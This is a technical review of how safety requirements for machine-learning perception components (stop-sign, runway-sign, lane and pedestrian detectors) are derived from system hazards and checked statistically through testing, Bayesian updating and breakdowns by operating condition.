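SR2 is less strict than it sounds. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false detection rate of 1% allows false detections in 360 frames an hour on a road with no stop signs.

If the 360 false frames allowed each hour are scattered at random and the car brakes only after three in a row, it will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may stay in view for three seconds and produce thirty false frames in a row. Twelve such boards an hour would also produce 360 false frames, and each board could trigger braking.

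The decision component can filter out more false detections by requiring more frames before it reacts. This also makes it more likely to miss a real sign, so engineers cannot set the limits in SR1 and SR2 separately.

SR3 has a different weakness, because it gives a distance but no tolerated failure rate. If it is read literally, a single frame in which the sign is 1.3 metres out of place breaks the requirement. It is more workable to use the 1.2 metres to define "correct location" in SR1, so that a misplaced sign counts as a miss. Either way, the distance must be based on the road layout in the operational design domain and be small enough that the car does not apply a sign on an exit lane to the main carriageway.

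### Why one averaged score does not cover all three

In the second stage of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues combine these three requirements into a single model requirement, MLR1, which requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. But a detector can satisfy MLR1 and still break each of the three safety requirements.

SR1 requires a recall of 0.95, but an average precision of 0.90 guarantees a recall of only 0.90, because average precision can't be higher than the detector's highest recall. Even that recall is guaranteed only if the car accepts every box the detector returns, including those with very low confidence.

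The test set determines whether the score reveals a violation of SR2. Suppose developers test on 1,000 frames that each contain one stop sign and 100 frames that contain none. The detector finds 950 of the signs and falsely reports a sign in 10 of the frames without one. Its false detection rate is 10%, ten times the limit in SR2. Its average precision is still at least 0.90, even if the 10 false boxes have the highest confidence scores, because they are few compared with the 950 correct ones.

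mAP is hard to relate to SR3 because it measures location by the overlap of boxes in the image, not in metres. If the detector's box for a sign 0.75 metres wide is the right size but shifted sideways until the intersection over union (IoU) falls to 0.5, the sign's estimated position is off by only 0.25 metres, well within the limit. Errors in depth are much larger. At 40 metres, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows the same sign about 19 pixels wide. If the box is one pixel too narrow and one too short, the IoU is still about 0.9, but a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign more than two metres too far away.

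Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, which means calculating real distances from the video in the development data. They describe using these distances to show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. That would show that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary, but for a safety argument the engineers need the converse, that every box that passes the overlap test is within 1.2 metres.

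AMLAS also requires the team to validate the translated requirements. Domain experts can review them, or the team can simulate a system that meets them in a set of scenarios. The simulation helps only if it reproduces the clustering of dropped frames. If the simulated detector drops 5% of frames at random, the car will almost always stop in time, and the team will approve a requirement that permits dangerous behaviour.

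A companion requirement, MLR2, applies the same mAP across ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. This could reveal misses concentrated on half-hidden signs, if developers calculate the score separately for those signs. The simplest remedy for the other gaps would be to replace the single score with limits on signs missed before the braking point, false detections per hour and position error in metres.

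### Hazard studies and fault trees

The stop-sign example starts from one obvious hazard. In a more complicated system, engineers need a systematic way to find hazards and divide the tolerable risk among the components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a method and applies it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines.

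The analysis begins with what the mission must achieve. The vehicle has to recognise every object it was sent to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from equipment and dock by itself. A team then carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The team applies guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to each flow of data in the system to identify how it could go wrong.

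One of the flows runs from object detection to path planning. For the guide word "wrong value", the study gives misclassification as the cause. The possible consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision and a failed inspection. The mitigations include acoustic guidance, keeping as far away as possible when uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. The last mitigation introduces a performance requirement for the ML component into the analysis.

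The case builds on *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts HAZOP to systems with learned parts. The paper analyses such a system at three separate levels and then connects them. It applies this approach to underwater vehicles and identifies new guide words and new causes related to machine learning.

A HAZOP table can list several causes and several consequences for one deviation, so engineers can't easily turn it into probabilities. Dong and colleagues first write out chains of events, such as one from a misclassified object, through the vehicle's other software, to the loss of a safe distance. They then join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram with the system failure at the top and component failures at the bottom. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the failure above, so small probabilities roughly add.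 At an AND gate, all of them must happen, so the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

Engineers can allocate a risk by working down the fault tree. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance in one mission in 1,000, and the engineers assign half of this risk to misclassification. If no other safeguard can prevent the failure, the classifier is allowed a dangerous error in one mission in 2,000. If acoustic guidance catches 99 out of 100 such errors, both must fail for the vehicle to lose its safe distance (an AND gate), so the classifier is allowed a dangerous error in one mission in 20. But this hundredfold increase is not justified if the objects that confuse the camera also return weak echoes, because the two failures are then no longer independent.

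Dong and colleagues do not derive such numbers for their own case. They suggest basing the tolerable risk on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that there is little historical data on it. Without a figure at the top of the tree, they have none to allocate to the classifier. They urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting the data.

Their measure of classifier reliability avoids the problem of dependent frames by counting only the first frame in which each object is visible. A persistently misclassified object then counts as one failure rather than a few missed frames among thousands. The measure covers only the initial classification, and they leave requirements for location, timing and tracking to later work.

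For the risk at the top of the tree, Dong and colleagues list several principles from existing regulation:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), from British law, requires developers to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonable given the cost and effort.
- Globally at least equivalent (GALE), from French railway law, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
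- Substantial equivalence, which the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medical devices, asks for a comparison with a device already on the market.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the population group with the lowest natural mortality, and does not allow a new system to increase that group's risk significantly.

These principles can lead to very different targets. Comparison with an existing system requires a similar one with a known record, which novel robots often lack. ALARP gives no numerical target until someone decides what is reasonable. Dong and colleagues think human performance is the most promising benchmark for many learned systems, but researchers disagree about the margin. Proposed targets for self-driving cars range from being as safe as human drivers to being a hundred times safer, and the choice directly affects the requirement derived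 for the detector through the tree.

### A worked derivation for an aircraft

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (KBR, NASA Ames Research Center) derives a required recall from an allocated risk. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, which he adapted from a 2024 design by Dmitriev and colleagues.

Aviation regulators set a lower probability limit for failures with more severe effects. The analysis rates a failed warning as "minor" because pilots are also watching for the signs, and the limit for minor effects is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates a probability of 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. A four-hour flight has two signs on average, so the ML component's probability of failing to confirm any given sign must be at most 2×10⁻⁴.

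Pai includes the model's insufficient performance in the tree, whereas engineers usually include only random hardware failures. A trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. But the images arrive with certain frequencies, so the share of images that the model gets wrong can serve as a failure probability.

The component makes its decision from twelve consecutive images. That number follows from a top taxiing speed of 15.43 m/s (30 knots), a deceleration of 6 m/s², a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft travels about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. It covers the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for twelve images at about ten a second.

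The component confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if seven or more are misses. If the detector misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This reaches the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which makes the chance of failure about 5×10⁻⁵. In test terms, the detector needs a recall of at least 0.9.

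A detector that misses one image in ten can thus support a component that misses at most one sign in 5,000. The result depends strongly on the confirmation rule. Pai puts the highest tolerable miss rate at about 0.087 if the component needs seven detections and about 0.177 if it needs five. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a cruder formula, the Poisson distribution, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections. At that rate, Pai's formula gives a failure probability of about 4×10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

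Pai lists ten requirements, several of which state the same limit in two forms. Besides those already described, one requires that the miss rate on all future images not exceed 0.124. Pai calculates that developers need to test at least 26,393 independent images to show that the true rate is close enough to the measured one.

One requirement fits badly with the rest. It limits the proportion of misses in each set of twelve images to 0.187, which is the expected proportion plus one standard deviation. That allows two misses but not three, although the confirmation rule allows six. A detector with exactly the permitted miss rate of 0.1 would fail this requirement in about one in nine sets.

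The more serious weakness is that the formula assumes independent images. Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, as long as nobody uses it to verify that a detector meets them. Pai reasons that a detector can at best be consistently right and at worst consistently wrong, with random behaviour in between, so any detector shown to meet the resulting requirements will also meet the safety objective.

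But the recall requirement alone does not ensure this. A detector that detects the same nine signs out of ten in every image, and never the tenth, has a recall of 0.9, yet the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than one sign in 5,000 may be of a kind that the detector persistently misses. Pai requires developers to test with real image sequences against all ten requirements, which would reveal the problem because one of the requirements directly limits failures per sign. The safety argument therefore rests on the test of whole sequences, although the recall figure is useful for designing the detector.

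The example also covers only missed signs. It assumes a working camera and surroundings with nothing that could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they ignore false detections and misclassifications. The calculation sets no limit on false warnings, so it does not prevent engineers from choosing a confirmation rule that is too lax. Pai leaves full validation of the method, and its extension to poor images, to future research.

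### Tracing requirements for lane detection

Engineers also need to work backwards from a failed test to the part that caused the failure. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, seven of the 19 participants said it was hard to trace a missed performance target to its source in a system that combines learned models with ordinary code. One said that a module may work by itself but behave strangely when combined with another.

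In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to link every model requirement to a hazard. Their team at York includes several developers of AMLAS but considers that method too general on this point. Their example is a car that uses a camera and a learned lane detector to stay in the middle of a US highway lane at 31 m/s.

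| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception system | Limit to 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour the chance of misjudging the car's sideways position by over 0.66 m for longer than 143 frames in a row |
| Perception system | Do not rely on extrapolated lane markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| ML model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
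| ML model | Average mean squared error in the position of detected lanes below 0.66 m |

Shahbeigi and colleagues add requirements for the ML component between those for the perception system and those for the model. They write these in a template with fields for the context, the metric and its limit, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. By specifying the number of inputs, they can limit runs of errors rather than single ones. For example, the detector must not go 94 consecutive frames without reporting lane markings. This corresponds to the 0.94 seconds in the table, so the camera evidently takes 100 frames a second.

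The template makes clustering visible at the component level, but the model requirements are again averages. To derive the required accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors in successive frames reinforce each other, and require the cumulative probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. This gives a maximum error rate of 0.027, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, citing protection elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. The lower figure permits about four times as many errors, and the paper does not quantify how much the other protection contributes. If the validation results influenced that figure, the requirement depends partly on the performance of the model it is meant to assess.

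The calculation of the recall and precision limits still uses the stricter error rate of 0.027. But if nearly every frame contains lane markings, as on a highway, a detector that barely meets both limits makes errors in about 9% of frames.

The calculation also allows the detector to report no markings in up to 79.8% of frames. This limit assumes that frames are independent, and follows from 0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6×10⁻¹⁰. On a road with a 30-metre worn stretch, the car would pass through almost 100 consecutive frames without markings, and the detector would fail the requirement regardless of its average performance.

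An hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each has a failure probability of 6×10⁻¹⁰, the total is about 1.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, about 300 times the limit in the perception requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations to a later paper, which may resolve this discrepancy. They also say that a systematic failure, which certain inputs trigger every time, is unacceptable however low its probability. Developers must remove such failures and must repeat the safety process if validation reveals one.

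The position requirement has the same weakness as the other averages, since many small errors can mask a few large ones. Its units are also inconsistent, because mean squared error is measured in square metres. A value of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the perception requirement's limit of 0.66 metres.

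## How much a test result proves

A performance requirement limits how often a component may fail in future use, but a test measures how often it failed on one set of inputs. To conclude from the test that the component meets the requirement, engineers must assume that the test inputs resemble those the component will encounter and that the tests are independent of each other. They must also assume that the labels are correct and that neither the component nor its surroundings will change afterwards.

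### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that a system will meet in use. Dong and colleagues use it to define the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), which they write as λ:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x runs over all possible inputs, and Op(x) is the profile's probability density at x. I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it doesn't. λ is therefore the share of errors in an endless series of inputs drawn independently from the profile.

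With only a few situations, the integral becomes a sum of each situation's frequency times its error rate. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog, and only misses count as errors. Its developers test it on 900 signs in clear weather and 100 in fog. It misses 9 in clear weather and 20 in fog, a measured error rate of 2.9%.

| Profile | Clear | Fog | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
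| Test set | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Dry inland route | 99% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Foggy coast road | 70% | 30% | 6.7% |

A larger test set in the same proportions would not help the operator of the coast road. With a million signs, the developers would still measure about 2.9%.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how two careful testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system because their test sets contain different mixes of cases. A supplier promises 90% accuracy for a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and accepts it, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and rejects it. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

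Such a correction is easy if the profile is known, but a car's profile is hard to specify because it covers so many combinations of weather, light, road and traffic. Wiesbrock proposes building it from simpler parts. Engineers list the objects and conditions in the operational design domain, state how often each occurs, and describe dependencies, such as higher temperatures in summer, as functions. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Engineers can use these probabilities to draw representative test cases, decide when to stop testing and reweight old results. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method for automatic train operation.

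Somebody still has to measure or estimate the frequencies that go into such a model. If the share of fog on a route is between 5% and 15%, the example detector's λ is between about 2.0% and 3.9%, and testing more signs does not narrow that range.

### Tests without a failure

When a target is strict, a good component may get through the whole test without failing. This doesn't prove that it never fails. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

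(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

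| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One error in 1,000 inputs | 3,000 inputs |
| One missed sign in 50,000, as in the stop-sign example | 150,000 signs, or 300,000 miles |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, as for the lane-keeping car | 300 million hours |

One car would take more than 34,000 years to drive for 300 million hours. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the stop-sign test would then need about 237,000 signs instead of 150,000.

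For a rate well above zero, the question is how far the measured value may be from the true one. Pai's figure of 26,393 images for the runway-sign detector, in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, comes from a general result called Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai set the tolerated gap ε to 0.012 and the probability δ of exceeding it to 0.001. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of images, from about 26,400 to about 105,600. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number. With the original gap and a miss rate near 0.1, the approximation gives about 6,800 images. Both calculations require independent images.

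Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, ask when further random tests would stop exercising new behaviour. They derive an upper bound on the number of tests needed for a chosen level of adequacy, and check it on many pieces of Java code and an autonomous driving system. A team can use the bound to decide when to stop testing, but exercising most of a system's behaviour does not by itself show that its failure rate is low.

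*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) points out that developers cannot train on the data they keep for testing. If they have a fixed number of examples of stop signs in fog, a larger test set supports a firmer claim about the detector but leaves fewer examples for training it.

### When the trials are not independent

A test drive can produce thousands of frames in a few minutes. If 3,000 frames show 100 signs for 30 frames each, they contain much less information than 3,000 separate signs would. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average. For n frames in all, with m frames per sign and a correlation ρ between the results for any two frames of the same sign, it is

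n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The formula describes the precision of an average, so the limits in the middle rows are approximate. Developers can avoid most of the problem by counting each sign once, although signs on the same street on the same evening may still have a lot in common.

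Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how doubt about the independence of test outcomes affects an assessor's confidence that a classifier fails in at most 1% of cases. They took the most pessimistic view that the assessor's stated beliefs allowed. If the assessor is sure of independence, confidence grows with every success. With some doubt, it rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy, as they might in months of sunny motorway driving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers the similar case of an assessor who doubts that successive miles driven by autonomous vehicles are independent.

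### Updating an estimate with successes and failures

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of the success rate and updates it as results come in. The beta distribution is the usual choice when each result is either a success or a failure, and *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies it to measures such as recall. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the distribution after r successes and s failures is Beta(r + 1, s + 1), with a mean of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

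Suppose a detector finds 98 of 100 signs, a measured recall of 0.98. The distribution for its true recall is Beta(99, 3), which gives a 95% probability that the true recall is above 0.939. If the detector then finds 882 of another 900 signs, the measured recall is still 0.98. The assessor adds the new counts to get Beta(981, 21), and the lower limit rises to 0.971.

After a test without failures, this method gives an upper limit of about 3/(n + 1) on the failure rate, almost the same as before. Here the 95% is the probability that the rate is below the limit, but it depends on the starting distribution. Treating all rates as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ a starting probability of only one in 100 million.

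Herd and Burton conclude that single measured values tend to overstate performance. In a traffic-sign example in Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, the measured recall was 98%. A conservative estimate that allowed for measurement uncertainty was 96%, and including evidence about the model's calibration lowered it to about 95%. If the required recall were 97%, the detector would pass on its measured score but fail on either conservative estimate. Herd and Burton combined the measurement and calibration evidence using subjective logic, a method for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use the same method to work out how confident engineers can be that a component meets a numerical requirement.

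Counts of successes and failures do not suit a component that outputs a number. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) consider a network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. They describe the uncertainty in the network's error with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for unknown functions. For the whole aircraft, the quantity of interest is then the probability that it stays within a permitted distance of the line.

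### The reliability model of Dong and colleagues

An ordinary test gives results only for the exact inputs tried. Dong and colleagues add evidence about slightly different inputs, extending a model from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They explain the method with a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier labels points in a square. The points could represent red and green traffic lights.

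1. Partition the input space. They divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label. From the distances between differently labelled points, they chose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the profile. Kernel density estimation smooths the collected points into a continuous density. The density at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i.
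3. Estimate local correctness. They classify random points from each cell and calculate the share of errors, λᵢ. The data in a cell determine its true label. If a cell is empty, they use the majority of the classifier's own answers, and if it contains conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as wrong.
4. Combine the results. The overall estimate is λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, and the uncertainties of the separate estimates are combined too.

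| Data set | Test error | Average error over all cells | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the estimated λ is higher than the plain average over cells because the classifier's errors lie near the boundary between the two labels, where the profile is dense.

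The estimates are also well below the test errors, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this gap to the robustness of the classifiers, whose answers rarely change when the input changes slightly. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of λ, so robustness does not adequately explain such a large gap. The rule for empty cells may be partly responsible. If a classifier gets an entire empty cell wrong, the majority vote assigns the same wrong label and the cell counts as faultless. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this rule fails in regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label such regions.

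The published upper limit for the Siemens example is 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. But the paper's formula gives about 0.88% with the printed variance. The published limit is correct only if the column labelled as variance actually contains standard deviations.

The full method cannot handle images. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so splitting each value's range in two would create 2^196,608 cells, a number with over 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each picture (to eight numbers for their underwater vehicle). They estimate the profile in this compressed space and check a random sample of small regions around real pictures.

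Adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately disturbed pictures, lowered the estimated λ on two standard image collections. On one of them, CIFAR-10, λ fell even though the ordinary test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. The same training reduced performance more in a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can make the robot less reliable.

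The paper calls its solutions for images practical compromises. The method assumes that the collected data represent the operational profile, although developers often deliberately balance training data across categories. It also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which the paper says is hard to justify. For images, it counts only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of regions and ignores the uncertainty in the estimated profile and in the local error rates. The resulting upper limit could be too low even if every calculation is correct.

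### Whether testing can show very low failure rates

Critics have long argued that road testing alone cannot show that a driverless car is safe enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses a well-known version of this argument by the research organisation RAND, which used the same kind of confidence limit as the 3/n rule. If the average human driver has a fatal failure about once in 100 million miles, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car matches that rate takes 300 million miles without a fatal failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

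A fleet of several thousand cars could cover the distance in about a year, but those cars would meanwhile expose the public to the risk that the test was meant to rule out. Salako and Muhammad caution that such results apply only until the next major software update or change of environment, unless the analysis allows for the change.

One reply is that assessors do not start from nothing. They know how the software was developed, how it did in earlier tests and how similar systems have performed. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that this evidence supports, and then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is far below the target p. In the worst case, the remaining 10% lies just above p. Before testing, the odds in favour of the component are 9 to 1, and n trials without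 failure multiply them by about eⁿᵖ. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9)/p ≈ 0.75/p.

This reduces 300 million miles to 75 million. With a prior confidence of only 50%, the assessor would need about 2.9/p trials, almost as many as under the 3/n rule. Prior evidence makes testing very short only when the assessor is already close to 95% confident. The 90% in the example is confidence in a failure rate far below the target. Salako and Muhammad recommend obtaining such figures through structured expert judgement, which makes the reasoning easier to check but can't make up for missing evidence.

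A single failure can also reduce confidence by far more than many successes have raised it. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a classifier fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. If the assessor knows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, regaining 95% confidence takes about 10¹³ further classifications without failure, a thousand times as many as in an analysis that ignores the type of failure. If the prior evidence leaves open that one type of error might be practically impossible, observing that type reduces confidence to zero, and no later run of successes restores it. A component can therefore look much safer when its operating log records failures without their type.

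Engineers can also add redundancy. Delseny and colleagues advise an independent safeguard at system level whenever a model's uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 trials would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, and testing each channel takes only 30,000 trials without failure. But if just 1% of one channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as thick fog, both fail together about once in a million trials. Testing the pair to show that both fail together no more than once in 100 million trials would again take 300 million trials. The case for redundancy therefore depends mostly on engineering reasons why the channels should not fail together, such as their use of different kinds of sensor.

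A third option is to set targets that are practical to test. Pai turned a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per runway sign into a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image, which can be checked with a few thousand independent images. Because misses within a sequence are not independent, that check does not confirm the limit per sign. Confirming that limit directly would take about 15,000 signs without a failure, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. A test that large is conceivable for a warning system whose failure has only minor effects. No direct test on that scale could confirm the lane-keeping car's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

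## Breaking performance down by operating conditions

To adjust a test result for a different mix of weather or traffic, engineers need to know how the component performs in each condition, not just on average. Developers therefore divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, assign every test sample to one, and report results for each situation.

### Dividing the domain into situations

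A situation is one combination of conditions, such as fog at dusk. Developers list the features they expect to affect the component and divide each into a few levels. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
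| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

In the paper's method, each row of a large table lists the levels of the operating conditions for one image. In its example, one image has no rain, fog or glare, and another has light rain, no fog and a glare angle of 60. A developer can filter the rows to collect all the images of one situation and calculate recall for those alone.

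The levels need definitions that different annotators would apply in the same way. One annotator may label fog "low" where another labels it "medium", and no visible boundary separates dusk from night. Measurable definitions, such as visibility in metres or the height of the sun, avoid some of these disagreements, but they require measurements recorded when the camera took the picture.

Breaking performance down by operating conditions is especially important for safety test sets. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain a larger share of difficult but realistic cases than occurs naturally. A pooled score on such data doesn't measure performance in either ordinary driving or the hard cases.

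### Opinions and contracts in CUBICS

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) turns this kind of breakdown into a statistical method. It describes the ODD by several context dimensions, each with a few possible values. For example, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The method assumes that the component's probability of failure is roughly constant within each situation.

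The component then gets a safety contract with two parts. The assumptions describe which situation the component is probably in. The guarantees describe how likely it is to behave safely in each situation, based on tests, analyses, field data and expert judgement.

Both parts use subjective logic, the method for reasoning with uncertain beliefs that Herd and Burton applied to recall. An opinion about a yes-or-no claim consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. To calculate them, engineers add up the number of successes r, the number of failures s and a constant W to get a total N, then divide each of the three by N:

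b = r/N, d = s/N, u = W/N

W is the weight of the starting assumption, which Herd and colleagues set to 2. The expected probability of success is

E = b + a × u

where a, the base rate, is the probability that engineers would assign without any evidence. The default is 0.5.

In one experiment, a detector found 5 people in fog at dawn or dusk and missed 17. Dividing by 5 + 17 + 2 = 24 gives belief b = 5/24 = 0.208, disbelief d = 17/24 = 0.708 and uncertainty u = 2/24 = 0.083. The expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25, slightly above the measured 5/22 = 0.227 because the starting assumption pulls it towards 0.5. The same counts correspond to a Beta(6, 18) distribution, which gives a 95% probability that the true recall is between about 0.10 and 0.44.

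An opinion about the context works the same way but can cover more than two values. For weather, it contains a belief for each kind of weather and one shared uncertainty. To get an opinion about whole situations, Herd and colleagues multiply the opinions about the separate dimensions. Multiplying requires the dimensions to be independent, and weather and time of day often are not. Suppose a route has fog 2% of the time, and dawn and dusk make up 10% of driving. Multiplying gives 0.2% for fog at dawn or dusk. If half of all fog occurs at those hours, the correct figure is 1%, five times as high. Engineers can avoid this error by counting the combinations directly.

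An operation called deduction then combines the contract into a single opinion for the component, which Herd and colleagues call the marginal guarantee. Its expected value weights each situation by its probability, as in the earlier calculation of λ from the operational profile:

E(safe) = Σ E(sᵢ) × E(safe in sᵢ)

The contracts could also be linked, so that the guarantee for a pedestrian detector becomes an assumption of the software that plans the car's path. Herd and colleagues leave this to later work and test only single components.

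### Results on street scenes

Herd and colleagues first checked the method in a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. The estimates were almost completely uncertain at first and moved towards the true rates over 5,000 simulated cycles. The distributions stayed wider for rare situations than for common ones.

They then trained YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They evaluated it on the collection's 10,000 validation images, using the annotators' labels for weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one trial.

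| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall almost equals the recall on clear days, so a reader who saw only the pooled figure would miss the problem in fog. The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1% of the 24,650 people in the data, so even if the detector had found all of them, the pooled recall would have risen by only 0.0007.

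Chance is an unlikely explanation for the low recall in fog, even with only 22 observations. If the true recall were 0.65, a detector would find 5 or fewer of 22 people about once in 16,000 tests, assuming the trials were independent. They may not be, because several of the people can appear in the same picture.

Herd and colleagues distinguish situations where a detector is clearly weak, which call for a better model, from situations where it looks adequate but the evidence is thin, which call for more tests. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. That is odd, because the expected recall is 0.25 and even the top of the 95% range is well below the recall on clear days. The data show that the detector is weak in these conditions, though not exactly how weak. Herd and colleagues advise keeping the car out of such conditions or giving them priority in testing and data collection,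 which is sensible whichever group they belong to.

Herd and colleagues also compared the marginal guarantee with the pooled estimate. Both gave an expected recall of 0.6532 for people, but the uncertainty was about 21 times larger in the marginal guarantee (0.00174) than in the pooled estimate (0.000081). For bicycles, cars and trucks, it was between 15 and 25 times larger.

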